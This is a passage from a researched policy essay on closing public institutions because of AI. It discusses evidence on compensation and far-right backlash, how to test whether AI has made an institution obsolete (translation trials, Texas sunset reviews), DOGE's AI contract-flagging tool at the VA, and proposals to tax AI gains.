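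Other governments might struggle to repeat this result. Spanish mining had employed close to 100,000 people in the mid-20th century, as Bolet and colleagues note, but only a small remnant was left for the agreement to close, and the state could afford to compensate it. The election also came only six months after the deal, before most of the money could have arrived. The vote therefore reflected people's reaction to a promise, and we can't tell from it whether people in the coal towns trusted the government more or less years later.

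### German regional spending and the far right

*Can Regional Policy Stabilize Structural Transformation?* (Heddesheimer, Hilbig and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on what kind of money matters. The study, published by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, examines whether the far-right AfD gained less where seven federal ministries spent more through 22 programs for struggling regions. It uses spending figures for 2022 and results from state elections in Lower Saxony in 2022 and in Bavaria and Hesse in 2023. The researchers compared the change in each area's AfD vote since the previous state election, in 2017 or 2018, with the change in other parts of the same state.

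The table shows how the AfD's vote share changed, relative to other areas, when spending of each kind was one standard deviation higher. For infrastructure, one standard deviation is about €52 per resident.

| Kind of spending | Change in AfD vote share (percentage points) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | −0.23 | Yes |
| Support for businesses | −0.13 | No |
| Civil society and democracy | +0.03 | No |

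Within these groups, broadband spending had a clear effect, as did a program that helps regions build new industries around local research. Infrastructure spending made a detectable difference only in counties where many people worked in high-emission industries. There, an extra €100 per resident went with an AfD vote about 1 point lower. The typical county received about €15 per resident, so an extra €100 would be a big increase.

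Social Europe's *Targeted Infrastructure Spending Slows AfD Gains In Germany’s Industrial Heartlands* (2026) illustrates its finding with two similar Bavarian districts. Cham received €281 per resident, almost all of it for infrastructure, and the AfD gained 4.9 points there between 2018 and 2023, compared with 7.8 in Dillingen an der Donau. The researchers think voters respond more to projects they can see and credit to the state than to transfers to firms. They acknowledge that the effects are modest and that the AfD gained across the country whatever the state spent.

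The table leaves open whether involving citizens helps, because the civil society programs had budgets of at most about €5 per resident, compared with more than €500 for infrastructure in the best-funded county. Their results also varied. A program that helps municipalities plan for population change, partly by consulting residents, was associated with a lower AfD vote, while one that funds community centers was associated with a higher vote. Because the researchers tested 15 programs, one of them could easily look significant by chance.

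The study's before-and-after comparison is imperfect. The funding system dates from 2020, but it combined programs that in many cases already existed, so counties that received a lot in 2022 may also have received a lot before 2018. The elections were all in western states, so the results may not apply to Lusatia or Saxony-Anhalt. The money also went to struggling regions whether or not anything had closed there, so the study is only indirect evidence of how people react to aid after a closure.

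### What compensation leaves out

Compensation can't reduce backlash among people who don't know they received it. *Climate policy, political attitudes and populist backlash* (Steckel, Konc and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of about 2,000 German households, conducted four times during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The government had paid households a few hundred euros each and cut energy taxes, but about 60% of the sample didn't know they had been compensated. Among these people, a rise in electricity costs increased support for the AfD by 5 percentage points. The increase was not statistically significant for the sample as a whole. People who overlooked the payments may already have distrusted the government, and a higher bill is a much smaller loss than a job. Still, the finding fits the German evidence that visible projects have more effect.

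Compensation can also draw attention to the loss. Heddesheimer and colleagues cite research on American trade policy by Minju Kim and Robert Gulotty, who found that compensation could lose the governing party votes in places that trade had barely affected, apparently because it made people there anxious about their own jobs. The form of compensation matters too. Bolet and colleagues cite surveys in coal regions of the United States and India, where people preferred spending on the whole community to payments for the affected workers alone. Other research they cite suggests that people tend to see cash as a bribe and public facilities as a more appropriate form of help.

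Losing a job can also mean losing status. A miner or an engineer may have spent decades becoming good at work that others respected, and early retirement replaces the income but not the respect. Heddesheimer and colleagues argue that this loss is sharper when politicians declare that an industry has no future, because workers may take this as a judgment on themselves. A town can also regain as many jobs as it lost while few of them go to the people who lost the old ones. The Congressional Research Service points out that people who lose work at a base may lack the skills that the redeveloped site requires, or may have to move away and accept lower pay.

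Closing an institution also hurts people who used it but never worked for it. Severance pay for a nurse does nothing for a patient who now has to travel an hour to the nearest hospital. Only a replacement service can make up for that loss, and whoever designs the compensation may overlook it. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, has found correlations between local public services and support for anti-democratic parties, but warns against treating them as cause and effect.

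People may also resent whoever gained from a closure, which could be why sales of East German firms to their own managers caused almost no backlash. Severance pay does nothing about that resentment, but procedural changes such as publishing the bids and giving local buyers a fair chance might reduce it.

### How to separate money from procedure

Money and procedure are hard to separate partly because one often produces the other. The Spanish unions used their place in the negotiations to win better terms, so their members got a say and a pension in the same deal. To measure each effect, researchers would need similar closures in all four combinations of aid and voice. Suppose they asked residents five years later whether they distrusted the government, with these invented results:

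| | No hearing before the decision | Hearing before the decision |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 50% | 46% |
| Aid | 40% | 30% |

Here aid reduces distrust by 10 points without a hearing and by 16 with one. A hearing reduces it by 4 points without aid and by 10 with it. Someone who saw only the 50% distrust with neither and the 30% with both would know that together they reduced distrust by 20 points, but not how much each contributed.

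The Baltic towns had neither aid nor a say in the decisions, while the American base towns and Spanish coal towns had some of both. There are only rough examples of places that had one without the other. East Germany received enormous public transfers, but its people had little say over their firms. Canadian coal towns were consulted but got only a weak promise of funds. These places differ in too many other ways for a comparison to separate the effect of money from the effect of procedure.

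A government that planned to close many similar offices could run a much better test. Suppose it had 80 local tax offices under review and offered the same severance terms at all of them. It could pick 40 at random, give their staff and neighbors a hearing before the list was final, and survey trust in all 80 places before the decision and for years afterward. The analysis would have to keep every office in its original group, including any that the hearings saved. Otherwise it would compare only the offices with the weakest case for staying open in one group with all the offices in the other.

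Testing the effect of money the same way is harder to justify, because it could mean denying help to people who need it. But if a redevelopment fund could not reach every town at once, a second draw could decide which towns received money first.

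## How could anyone establish that AI has made an institution obsolete?

Anyone who proposes closing an institution because of AI should first show that it is obsolete, because compensation and a fair hearing can soften a closure but can't justify closing an institution that people still need. Deficits, complaints and falling demand don't show that an institution is obsolete, because each has several possible causes.

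### Four causes of decline

Suppose a public translation service used to translate 100 million words a year and now translates 60 million. AI may be translating the rest, but it's also possible that demand fell for other reasons, the government underfunded the service, or the service is unpopular. Finding out what happened to the other 40 million words helps distinguish these causes.

| Cause | What happened to the 40 million words | Evidence that would confirm it |
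|---|---|---|
| AI performs the function | AI translates them | Readers get translations at least as good, without help from the service's staff |
| Demand has fallen for other reasons | Nobody needs them translated | The decline began before AI could do the work, or also occurs where nobody uses AI |
| The service lacks funds | They are waiting, or clients gave up | Budget cuts came before the delays, and output recovers when the money returns |
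| The service is unpopular | Ministers or clients sent them to a provider they preferred | Complaints concern cost, managers or politics, and no substitute has done better in a fair comparison |

The cause of a service's decline matters because the remedies differ. A service that nobody needs may be a good candidate for closure, but if AI isn't the reason, demand could return. An underfunded service needs a decision about its budget, and an unpopular one may only need new managers.

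Real cases are rarely this clear. Canada's Translation Bureau, which serves federal departments, plans to shed 339 employees over five years by not replacing people who leave. BNN Bloomberg's *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026) reports that the bureau's business plan cites falling demand for traditional translation, as departments turn to free online tools or pay for their own AI tools. AI has evidently taken some of the work, but a department's choice shows only that it found the tool cheaper or more convenient. The employees' union points out that more than 90% of federal translation is from English into French. French speakers therefore encounter most of the errors, and the officials who chose the tool may never notice them.

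Lack of money was the more obvious problem at Canada's Courts Administration Service, which supports the federal courts. Slator's *Canada's Courts Service Warns Budget Squeeze Leads to Language Cuts* says the service warned in 2024 that it would have to stop translating unless it got more money. The courts still had a legal duty to work in both English and French.

One cause can also produce another. For example, a budget cut lengthens the wait for translations, clients turn to a free tool, and the finance ministry then cites falling demand to justify the next cut. An investigator therefore needs the date of each change as well as the totals.

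### What a list of tasks can miss

Even if AI performs all of an institution's documented tasks, the institution may do something valuable that nobody wrote down. Hartzog and Silbey, law professors who argue that AI destroys institutions, make the strongest case for caution. They define an institution as the shared norms of a field such as medicine or higher education, which hospitals and colleges put into practice. Closing many colleges might destroy higher education in this sense, though closing one would not.

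Their best argument applies whether AI does the work well or badly. When an experienced employee hands a job to a successor, the two of them pass on know-how and adapt it to new circumstances. If AI does the job well, the handover stops and people lose the skill, but if it does the job badly, somebody must find and fix the mistakes.

Hartzog and Silbey also worry about AI's effects on decisions and relationships. When an AI filter rejects a medical bill, the patient may learn that care costs more but not whether there was a good reason. They cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile launch that turned out to be a false alarm. They argue that an AI system has nothing at stake and no impetus to challenge a decision. Colleagues who deal mainly with AI also get less practice at handling disagreement with each other. These losses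 would appear slowly, so a short trial that compared only the finished work could miss them.

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, makes the strongest objection, which Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* summarizes. He argues that Hartzog and Silbey seem to compare AI with institutions as they ought to work, though they concede that real ones have long been fragile and ineffective. Someone who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help at all.

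Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, thinks the objection is somewhat beside the point. In his reading, Perlman wants to weigh costs and benefits in the ordinary way, while Hartzog and Silbey see a threat so severe and irreversible that it calls for precaution. Precaution makes some sense for closures, because a disbanded staff is hard to reassemble. But any institution can claim hidden functions, so its defenders should have to name them and explain how anyone would notice their loss.

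Sahil Lavingia, a software entrepreneur working on the computer systems of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), takes nearly the opposite view in Every's *After automation*. He argues that institutions rarely reform without a crisis because no one person can get through the paperwork and layers of management. He thinks one determined person with AI agents can, and that every institution from tax agencies to universities can be refounded.

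Lavingia's example is the Individual Master File, the database of Americans' tax records, which dates from 1962. It runs on millions of lines of code in an old language that fewer and fewer programmers can read. Lavingia writes that it survived because no human team could replace it, not because anyone liked it. Small teams at the IRS are now rebuilding it with AI. The example supports the broader point that an institution's oddities may survive because fixing them was too expensive, rather than because they serve some hidden purpose.

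This is hard to extend to universities, because a tax database has a right answer to check against. If the old and new systems calculate different bills for the same taxpayer, one of them is wrong. Nobody has a comparable specification for a university, and reading all its regulations would not reveal what it does for its town. Being able to rebuild an institution also doesn't give one person the right to decide what it is for. Lavingia himself recalls that in 1998 the Senate forced the IRS to answer its phones, after hearings on taxpayers' horror stories. Besides overcoming paperwork, those hearings let taxpayers say what the agency owed them.

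If Lavingia is right about the cost of rebuilding, the case for closing institutions is also weaker. The IRS, for example, is replacing its database while continuing to do the same job. An institution can even outlive its original purpose. The March of Dimes, an American charity, set out to cure polio and, after the vaccine succeeded, turned to preventing birth defects and infant deaths. A fair test of obsolescence therefore compares AI alone with both the institution as it is now and the institution as it could be after adopting AI.

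### Who supplies the evidence

The people who know an institution best usually gain or lose by what they report. Congress required a recent Pentagon report on the military's spare capacity, which outsiders can't read. A Pentagon official told Taxpayers for Common Sense that the report's data were thoroughly unreliable because base commanders had reported their own spare space. When a commander declares space to be spare, the base loses 85% of the money for maintaining it.

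The last public estimate, from 2017, was that 19% of the military's capacity was excess, or 22% based on its projected needs for 2019. The Pentagon wanted another round of closures at the time, so it had a reason to report a high number. But its method lowered the estimate, because the Pentagon assumed the military had no spare capacity in 1989, the baseline year, and the closures that followed showed it had plenty.

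Companies that sell AI can gain when an institution is wrongly judged obsolete. A vendor whose product replaces a public service has reason to count the tasks the product does well and ignore the rest. Lavingia works on the system he offers as proof. Every published his argument in a collection whose presenting partners include Lovable, which sells an AI tool for building software. He may still be right, but these connections are reasons to look for independent results.

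A government that builds its own AI has a stake too. The Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026) announced the government-wide rollout of a translation tool after what it called a successful pilot in seven departments and agencies. It reported that the tool had translated more than 300 million words but gave no error rate. In November, MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reported many errors in the tool's first six months. The government is more cautious when it advises its own staff. Parks Canada's *Discover GCtranslate* (2026) warns them that the tool may make mistakes and does not replace trained translators.

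Independent auditors and better incentives can correct some of this bias. For example, a base commander would have less reason to hide spare space if the base kept its maintenance money for three years after declaring it.

### Why activity is a poor measure

Those 300 million words measure activity, which can grow much faster than what the public receives. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured this gap in software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier and compared how their output changed. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

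| Measure | Output after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved batches of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to stages that still need people, such as reviewing code. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model shows what this implies:

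output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the work AI supplies to a stage, H is the human effort at that stage, and both start at 1. The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25, while the equal weights are an assumption for illustration. If A doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. However large A becomes, output rises by no more than 26%, because the fixed amount of human effort limits it.

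New apps also became more common in most of the study's four app marketplaces, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of them. The apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet. The study has no direct measure of quality and leaves out software that companies write for themselves, so the release count may understate AI's benefits. The bottleneck could also shrink as AI gets better at reviewing code.

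A manager who counted commits might conclude that AI had nearly tripled what programmers deliver and dismiss the people who review the code, even though review is the stage that limits how much software reaches users. Any institution could make the same mistake if it counts words translated or forms processed instead of checking whether people got what they needed.

### How Texas decides whether an agency is still needed

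The nearest existing test of obsolescence is the sunset review, in which a law sets an expiry date for an agency and legislators consider whether to renew it. Texas has done this since 1977. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) lists 134 agencies and other bodies due for review over 12 years. The commission has ten legislators, two members of the public and a professional staff. It advises the legislature, which decides.

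The current cycle runs as follows:

- By September 2025, each agency under review submitted an evaluation of itself.
- From then until January 2027, the staff check the evaluations, take confidential comments and publish their findings. The commission holds a public hearing on each agency and votes on what to recommend.
- From January to June 2027, the legislature considers a bill for each agency, which can renew it for up to 12 years.
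- An agency without a renewal ceases to exist in law but may take up to a year to finish its business.

The agency gives the first account of itself, much as the base commanders did, but the commission must verify that account and can compel witnesses and documents. Because abolition is the default, an agency's supporters must pass a bill to save it, and its opponents can abolish it by blocking that bill.

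The law gives the commission 15 general criteria. They include whether the agency has dealt with the problem it was set up to address, how far its work duplicates that of other agencies, and whether abolishing it would cost the state federal money. The most recently added criterion covers how the agency uses and oversees AI, not whether AI could replace it. An older criterion, whether "alternative methods" of performing a function could adequately serve the public, comes closer to addressing replacement. The criteria are unranked, unlike those for closing military bases.

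The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. They led the state to abolish 42 agencies and programs outright, about one for every 14 reviews, and another 54 whose functions it transferred or merged into other bodies. Most reviews therefore ended in renewal, often with changes. The totals don't show whether this was because most agencies were still needed or because they had strong defenders.

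The end of an agency doesn't prove that its function was obsolete either. Reviewers found that the Texas Lottery Commission had often been passive in critical parts of its work. The legislature did not renew it in 2025, so it expired that September, but legislators moved the lottery to another department. Automatic expiry can also threaten an agency that is still needed. In 2009 a bill to renew the state's transportation department failed, and the Texas Comptroller notes that legislators had to hold a special session to keep the department going.

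A 12-year review cycle is slow compared with how quickly AI can be adopted. Canada's translation tool went from first launch to a government-wide rollout in about a year. The Texas legislature can set an earlier date, as it did by giving the lottery until 2029, but most of the state's courts and public universities are outside the review system.

### A trial for a translation service

A sunset review collects evidence about an agency, but it doesn't test a replacement. Suppose the translation service that handles 60 million words a year agreed to test one. It would first list its functions, including the ones clients don't see. An independent examiner would then publish a standard for each function before anyone had seen a result. The numbers below are invented.

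| Function | Test over one year | Standard for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Routine documents | Both translate the same 10,000, chosen at random | Serious-error rate at most 0.5 percentage points above the service's |
| Legal texts and safety notices | Both translate every one | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 with a serious error |
| Interpreting at hearings | The AI system works beside interpreters | No more misunderstandings than with interpreters |
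| Official terminology | Both propose translations of 200 new terms | Outside linguists accept at least as many |
| Checking and updating the AI system | The government names who would do this after closure | A qualified team with secure funding |
| Answering for mistakes | Examiners file test complaints | A named official corrects each within two days |

The row about checking the AI system is easy to overlook. Canada's tool was trained on the Translation Bureau's archive, which the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate* (2025) puts at eight billion words. The Bureau's translators judge its output, and the government plans to retrain it periodically on data that professionals have selected. A government that closed such a bureau would lose its supply of new examples and the people who notice the tool's errors. Hartzog and Silbey have this kind of loss in mind, and in this case it is specific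 enough to test.

The examiner also has to define a serious error. The Translation Bureau's *Using artificial intelligence for translation purposes* offers a starting point with its questions about whether a mistake could misinform people, endanger someone's health or safety, lead to legal action, or violate someone's language rights. During the trial, the service keeps its budget and staff so that cuts can't make it look worse. Its translators are not allowed to correct the AI system's work, because the trial would then measure their combined performance.

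Suppose reviewers who don't know which translation is which find serious errors in 100 of the service's 10,000 routine documents and 110 of the AI system's. The AI system's error rate is 0.1 percentage points higher. Allowing for chance, with the usual 95% confidence, the difference could be as high as about 0.4 points. The AI system passes because that is within the limit of 0.5.

That result depends on the reviewers finding both kinds of error equally well. *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander 2026) reports experts' warning that the more natural AI translation sounds, the harder it is to find the errors that matter. The examiner can test the reviewers by planting known mistakes. If they catch 90% of typical human errors but only 70% of typical AI errors, the true numbers are closer to 111 human errors and 157 AI errors. The gap grows to nearly 0.5 points before any allowance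 for chance, so the AI system no longer passes.

For legal texts and safety notices, the AI system would have to translate about 3,000 documents without a serious error to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 contain one. If the service handles only 900 a year, a year without a serious error would show only that the rate is below about 1 in 300. The examiner could not simply add old documents, because the AI system may have learned from their official translations. After one year, the government might therefore have good grounds to hand routine documents over to the AI system, but not to close the service.

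Closure would also require a fallback in case the AI system fails or its supplier withdraws it. The standard might be a standby team that can take over all urgent legal and safety work within 24 hours, which the examiner would test by switching off the AI system without warning twice during the year. The team would need regular work to keep its skills, so it would cost money every year. If the service costs $10 million a year, the AI system $2 million and the standby team $9 million, closing the service would add $1 million a year to costs.

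## What changes when the cause of closure is AI?

Even if a trial shows that AI can do everything a public institution does, someone has to decide whether and how to close it. The East German, American and coal closures are the best available guides, but some of their lessons depended on circumstances that AI changes.

### AI can outpace a commission

Germany's coal commission took about seven months to agree, and parliament took another year and a half to pass the laws. Canada's AI translation tool spread across the whole federal government in less time. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, worried in June 2026 that early government action on AI was at least a year out of step with the technology. Rita McGrath (2026) of Columbia Business School warns that workers could lose their jobs far faster, and with far less warning, than in earlier industrial transitions. These are predictions,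 and Amodei's company sells AI, but a commission that needs two years could easily rule on an institution after most of its users have left.

The speed of AI development mainly undermines long, fixed closure timetables. Germany could plan to close its last lignite plants in 2038 because engineers know roughly what a power station will do in 20 years, but nobody knows what AI tutoring will do that far ahead. A system that fails a trial in January may pass in December, or its supplier may withdraw the version that passed. Whoever decides on a closure would therefore need to repeat the trial shortly before the closure takes effect.

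The American base closures are more encouraging. The 1995 commission finished four months after it received the Pentagon's list, because Congress had settled five years earlier who would decide and by what rules. A state could pass a similar law now, before it has any closures to propose. The Treuhand was also quick, but partly because it decided in private.

Governments can also wind down an institution by doing nothing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), an openly speculative forecast, describes slow governments losing their functions to private AI services. In this scenario, the federal traffic safety agency has lost its purpose by the early 2030s because most cars drive themselves. Because no one decides to close such an agency, no one holds a hearing, and the people who still depend on it get worse service each year.

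### Many of the institutions are private

The Treuhand and the Pentagon owned what they closed. A state doesn't own its private colleges, so it can't simply put them on a closure list. The package rule is therefore much less useful here, because it stopped legislators from rescuing their local military bases but can't bind a college's trustees or its bank.

The coal phase-out is a closer match, since Germany closed privately owned plants by law and compensated their owners. But many of those plants could still have earned money, which gave their owners something to bargain with. The owner of a business that AI has made unprofitable has much less to bargain with, and may close it before any government makes an offer. The state can still bargain over notice of closure, customers' records and the transfer of services, and it can set terms for these in advance through licenses and subsidies.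 The German lesson that officials should publish how they calculate any payments also applies.

### The losers may not live in one town

The base commissioners could visit the towns that stood to lose a base. Suppose instead that AI ends the jobs of 3,000 translators spread evenly over 300 counties, each with 30,000 workers. Each county loses ten jobs, or one in 3,000. If all the translators worked in one county, it would lose one job in ten. No mayor will protest over ten jobs, and a difference-in-differences study of county votes would find no effect even if every translator was furious.

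Redevelopment grants and new roads can do little for people so widely dispersed. The findings about individuals apply better to closures caused by AI. Kellermann found lower trust among East Germans who had lost jobs, a group too small to change a town's average much. A closure can therefore cause distrust even if nobody protests. Unions and professional associations can speak for scattered workers, as Spain's mining unions did for miners, but many workers have neither.

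Some people who lose out when AI eliminates a job will never have held it. Anthropic's economic policy framework (2026) cites evidence that entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI have seen weaker employment growth in recent years. Someone who trains for a job that no longer exists gets no notice or severance pay, and a study that counts layoffs would not include them.

AI can also empty a college that is its town's main employer, and then the lessons about places apply in full. The same closure may hurt both a town and a profession.

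### A few companies may collect the gains

In the earlier example of the package rule, a member with a base accepted the rule because the district's $5 million share of the savings exceeded its expected loss of $2.5 million. If an AI supplier takes $60 million of every $100 million saved as its fee for doing the work, each district's share drops to $2 million, and the same member rejects the rule.

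Whether suppliers can charge that much depends on competition. *Lenny Mendonca & Martin Neil Baily see looming worker displacement* (2026) quotes an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold about 88% of the market for large language models sold to businesses. The three companies may still undercut one another, in which case taxpayers keep most of the savings.

People may also object to who profits, whatever the amount. In East Germany, the socialist vote rose where the Treuhand had sold firms to outsiders and hardly changed where it had sold them to their own managers. No study has tested whether the same holds for AI suppliers, so this is only an analogy. But publishing the bids and the contract takes little effort, and the Treuhand's secrecy gave people good reason to suspect wrongdoing.

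### The institution may be needed again

Finality was a strength of the American base-closure lists, because no legislator could bargain to have a base removed from them. But closing an institution for good is riskier when its replacement is an AI service that a company can withdraw or reprice.

Suppose an institution costs $10 million a year to run and an AI service replaces it for $2 million a year. Reopening the institution would cost $30 million, or $3 million a year spread over ten years. Before the closure, the government can refuse any price above $10 million a year and keep the institution. Afterwards, reopening and running it would cost $13 million a year, so the government is better off paying the supplier anything up to that amount, even though the institution used to cost only $10 million.

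A second supplier would limit that power. Mendonca and Baily want regulators to adapt the rules that followed the 2008 banking crisis to AI companies on which the financial system depends. These companies would have to prove that they have backup capacity and that customers could switch to a competitor in practice. Regulators would limit how much financial firms could rely on a single supplier, and the firms would have to show they could survive the failure of a major one. The proposal concerns finance, but a government could ask the same of an AI service before closing the institution it replaces.

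Germany's coal policy is a partial precedent, since the government paid owners to keep some lignite plants in reserve. But people are harder to keep in reserve than machinery. A year after a college closes, its lecturers will have found other work or retired.

### AI as adviser to the decider

AI can also recommend what to cut, though the best-documented case concerns contracts rather than institutions. In March 2025 DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, used an AI tool to look for contracts to cancel at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals. The investigative news outlet ProPublica obtained the tool's code and interviewed Sahil Lavingia, who wrote it. Lavingia, the software entrepreneur who thinks AI agents can refound institutions, worked at DOGE for nearly two months.

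President Trump had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the VA had about 76,000. Lavingia had no experience in health care or government. He finished a first version on his second day, using AI to help write it. According to ProPublica's analysis of the prompts, the tool worked in four steps:

1. It took only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words.
2. An older OpenAI model extracted details such as the contract's total value.
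3. The model read the same pages again and labeled the contract "munchable", meaning cancelable, if it did not directly support patient care or if VA staff could do the work themselves.
4. Lavingia gave the list to VA employees, with the munchable contracts at the top.

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Those valuations total about $37 billion, nearly half of the $78 billion the VA committed to contracts that fiscal year. The tool also flagged internet service for VA offices. It marked for cancellation a contract to maintain the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, because it found none of the details it searched for and classified the contract as administrative support.

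Some of these errors came from the old model and the missing pages. Other OpenAI models could read more than 50 times as much text, and public databases already listed the correct values. But a better model would not have fixed the instructions, which never properly defined essential work. The instructions were also biased toward cutting. ProPublica found that the only clarifications added after past errors dealt with contracts the tool had failed to flag.

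Lavingia conceded that mistakes were made and said he would never recommend simply doing what his code advised. He and the VA say that employees reviewed every contract before canceling it. Checking 2,000 contracts properly, at half an hour each, would take one person 25 weeks. The GAO found that the VA's acquisition centers lost an average of 15% of their contracting officials in 2025, according to U.S. Medicine.

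The VA was legally responsible for the cancellations, but it was hard to hold any particular person accountable. Employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. In an earlier round, before Lavingia arrived, employees had little say. One had only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited each justification to 255 characters. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, writes that the use of AI had not been disclosed, although Lavingia had posted a version of his code online in late March.

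That June, two members of the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs (2025) asked the VA's inspector general to investigate. Committee staff had counted more than 650 canceled contracts, most of which seemed to provide services to veterans or support critical operations. The senators complained that the VA had never supplied a complete and accurate list or explained its method. According to ProPublica, the VA replied that its reviews were careful and that veterans would not suffer. It is still unclear how many cancellations resulted from the tool. ProPublica found that at least two dozen contracts on the tool's list had been canceled, including one to maintain a gene sequencer used in cancer research.

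A court has since ruled on a similar case. DOGE used ChatGPT to pick out National Endowment for the Humanities grants that involved diversity, and the government canceled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026) reports that government lawyers argued that ChatGPT, not the government, had made any judgment about viewpoints. Judge Colleen McMahon rejected this argument in May 2026, writing that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument". She also ruled that DOGE had no authority to end the grants. *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (Katersky and Charalambous, 2026) quotes her finding that the review did not even resemble the agency's ordinary process.

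The American base-closure procedure had published criteria, certified data, an outside audit and named commissioners. These safeguards protected against most of what went wrong at the VA. They matter more when AI gives the advice, because it can produce recommendations much faster than people can check them.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

The U.S. Senate's *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by the Democrat Mark Warner and the Republican Mike Rounds, would create a commission on AI with ten voting members chosen by congressional leaders. Two representatives introduced a matching House bill in April, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Rep. Jacobs, Rep. Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare American Workers* (2026). The commission could summon witnesses and would have 13 months to recommend laws on matters such as retraining, unemployment insurance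 and taxes, but it could not close institutions.

The bill bars anyone with a personal or financial interest in the commission's work from serving on it, so it would not be a stakeholder commission like Germany's. The bill also exempts the commission from the federal law on access to government records, which could make its reasoning hard to check. The commission would forecast employment changes in each narrowly defined industry, so it might predict how many jobs colleges will lose. But it would not have to say which colleges a region still needs.

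A private commission with 20 members named by two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute, is already at work and will publish policy guides and a final report in 2027, according to City Colleges of Chicago's *AEI-Urban Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce* (2026). Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser on AI, doubts that policymakers need more discussion. She told Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, that the Senate held nine forums on AI in 2023 and 2024, and that the problem is the gap between naming solutions and building ways to achieve them. She was responding to a policy paper from OpenAI, but her complaint applies to commissions too.

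A second idea is to plan each closure in advance. After the 2008 crisis, US law required large banks to write "living wills", which are plans for failing in an orderly way. Yet Zhang (2026) observes that nobody seemed to bother with these plans when depositors fled Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. Zhang argues that the system was designed for trouble at a single bank and offers no reassurance in a general panic. Colleges could run into the same problem. If five neighboring colleges each plan to send their students to the other four, the plans are useless when all five close.

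Colleges already write something similar to living wills. The Higher Learning Commission's *HLC Approval of Teach-Out Arrangements* lists events, such as being put on probation by this US accreditor, that oblige a college to prepare a provisional plan for its students to finish their degrees. A New York State Senate bill would require a college to announce its closure a year ahead and to tell local governments, at least six months ahead where practical, what it plans to do with its buildings. If it shared services with them, it would also have to agree on a transition plan. These rules apply whatever the cause of the closure. Nobody appears to have proposed living wills specifically for institutions that AI might replace.

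The third group of proposals would tax the gains from AI. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes most of the plans in the table, and Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* describes Senator Mark Kelly's plan. Tokens are the small units of text that AI models process and AI companies charge for.

| Proposed by | Levy | Use of the money |
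|---|---|---|
| Representatives Casar, Jacobs and Foushee | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever raises more, with rates rising alongside unemployment | Jobs in construction, infrastructure and care |
| Senator Sanders | A one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | A public stake in the companies |
| Senator Wyden | An excise tax and changes to how data centers are taxed | Partly help for displaced workers |
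| Senator Warren | A tax based partly on data centers' energy use | Investment in workers |
| Senator Kelly | A contribution from AI companies, details unspecified | A fund to "reinvest in workers" |

Casar argues that a token tax would slow job losses as well as pay for new jobs. The economist Pascual Restrepo objects that taxing computing power would also slow uses such as drug discovery and weather forecasting, and could push AI development abroad, PYMNTS reports. In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, Bunn and Muresiano (2026) of the Tax Foundation, a think tank, object to spending the revenue on people displaced by AI. They point to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for workers hurt by trade. Few eligible people used it, partly because it was hard to show that trade had caused a particular layoff. They would rather improve unemployment insurance, which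 covers workers whatever the cause. A fund for towns that lose an institution could avoid the same problem by paying out for any closure.

AI companies have made proposals too. Anthropic's framework ties its policies to the unemployment rate. At around 10%, the company would support rules that slow the displacement of workers, provided they also bind all its competitors. At still higher rates, taxes on AI use might become necessary. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund to share the returns from AI with every citizen. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* welcomed the fund as a way to address inequality directly. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called the paper "cover for regulatory nihilism", and Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's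 New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* accuses OpenAI of proposing ideas it had helped defeat in California.

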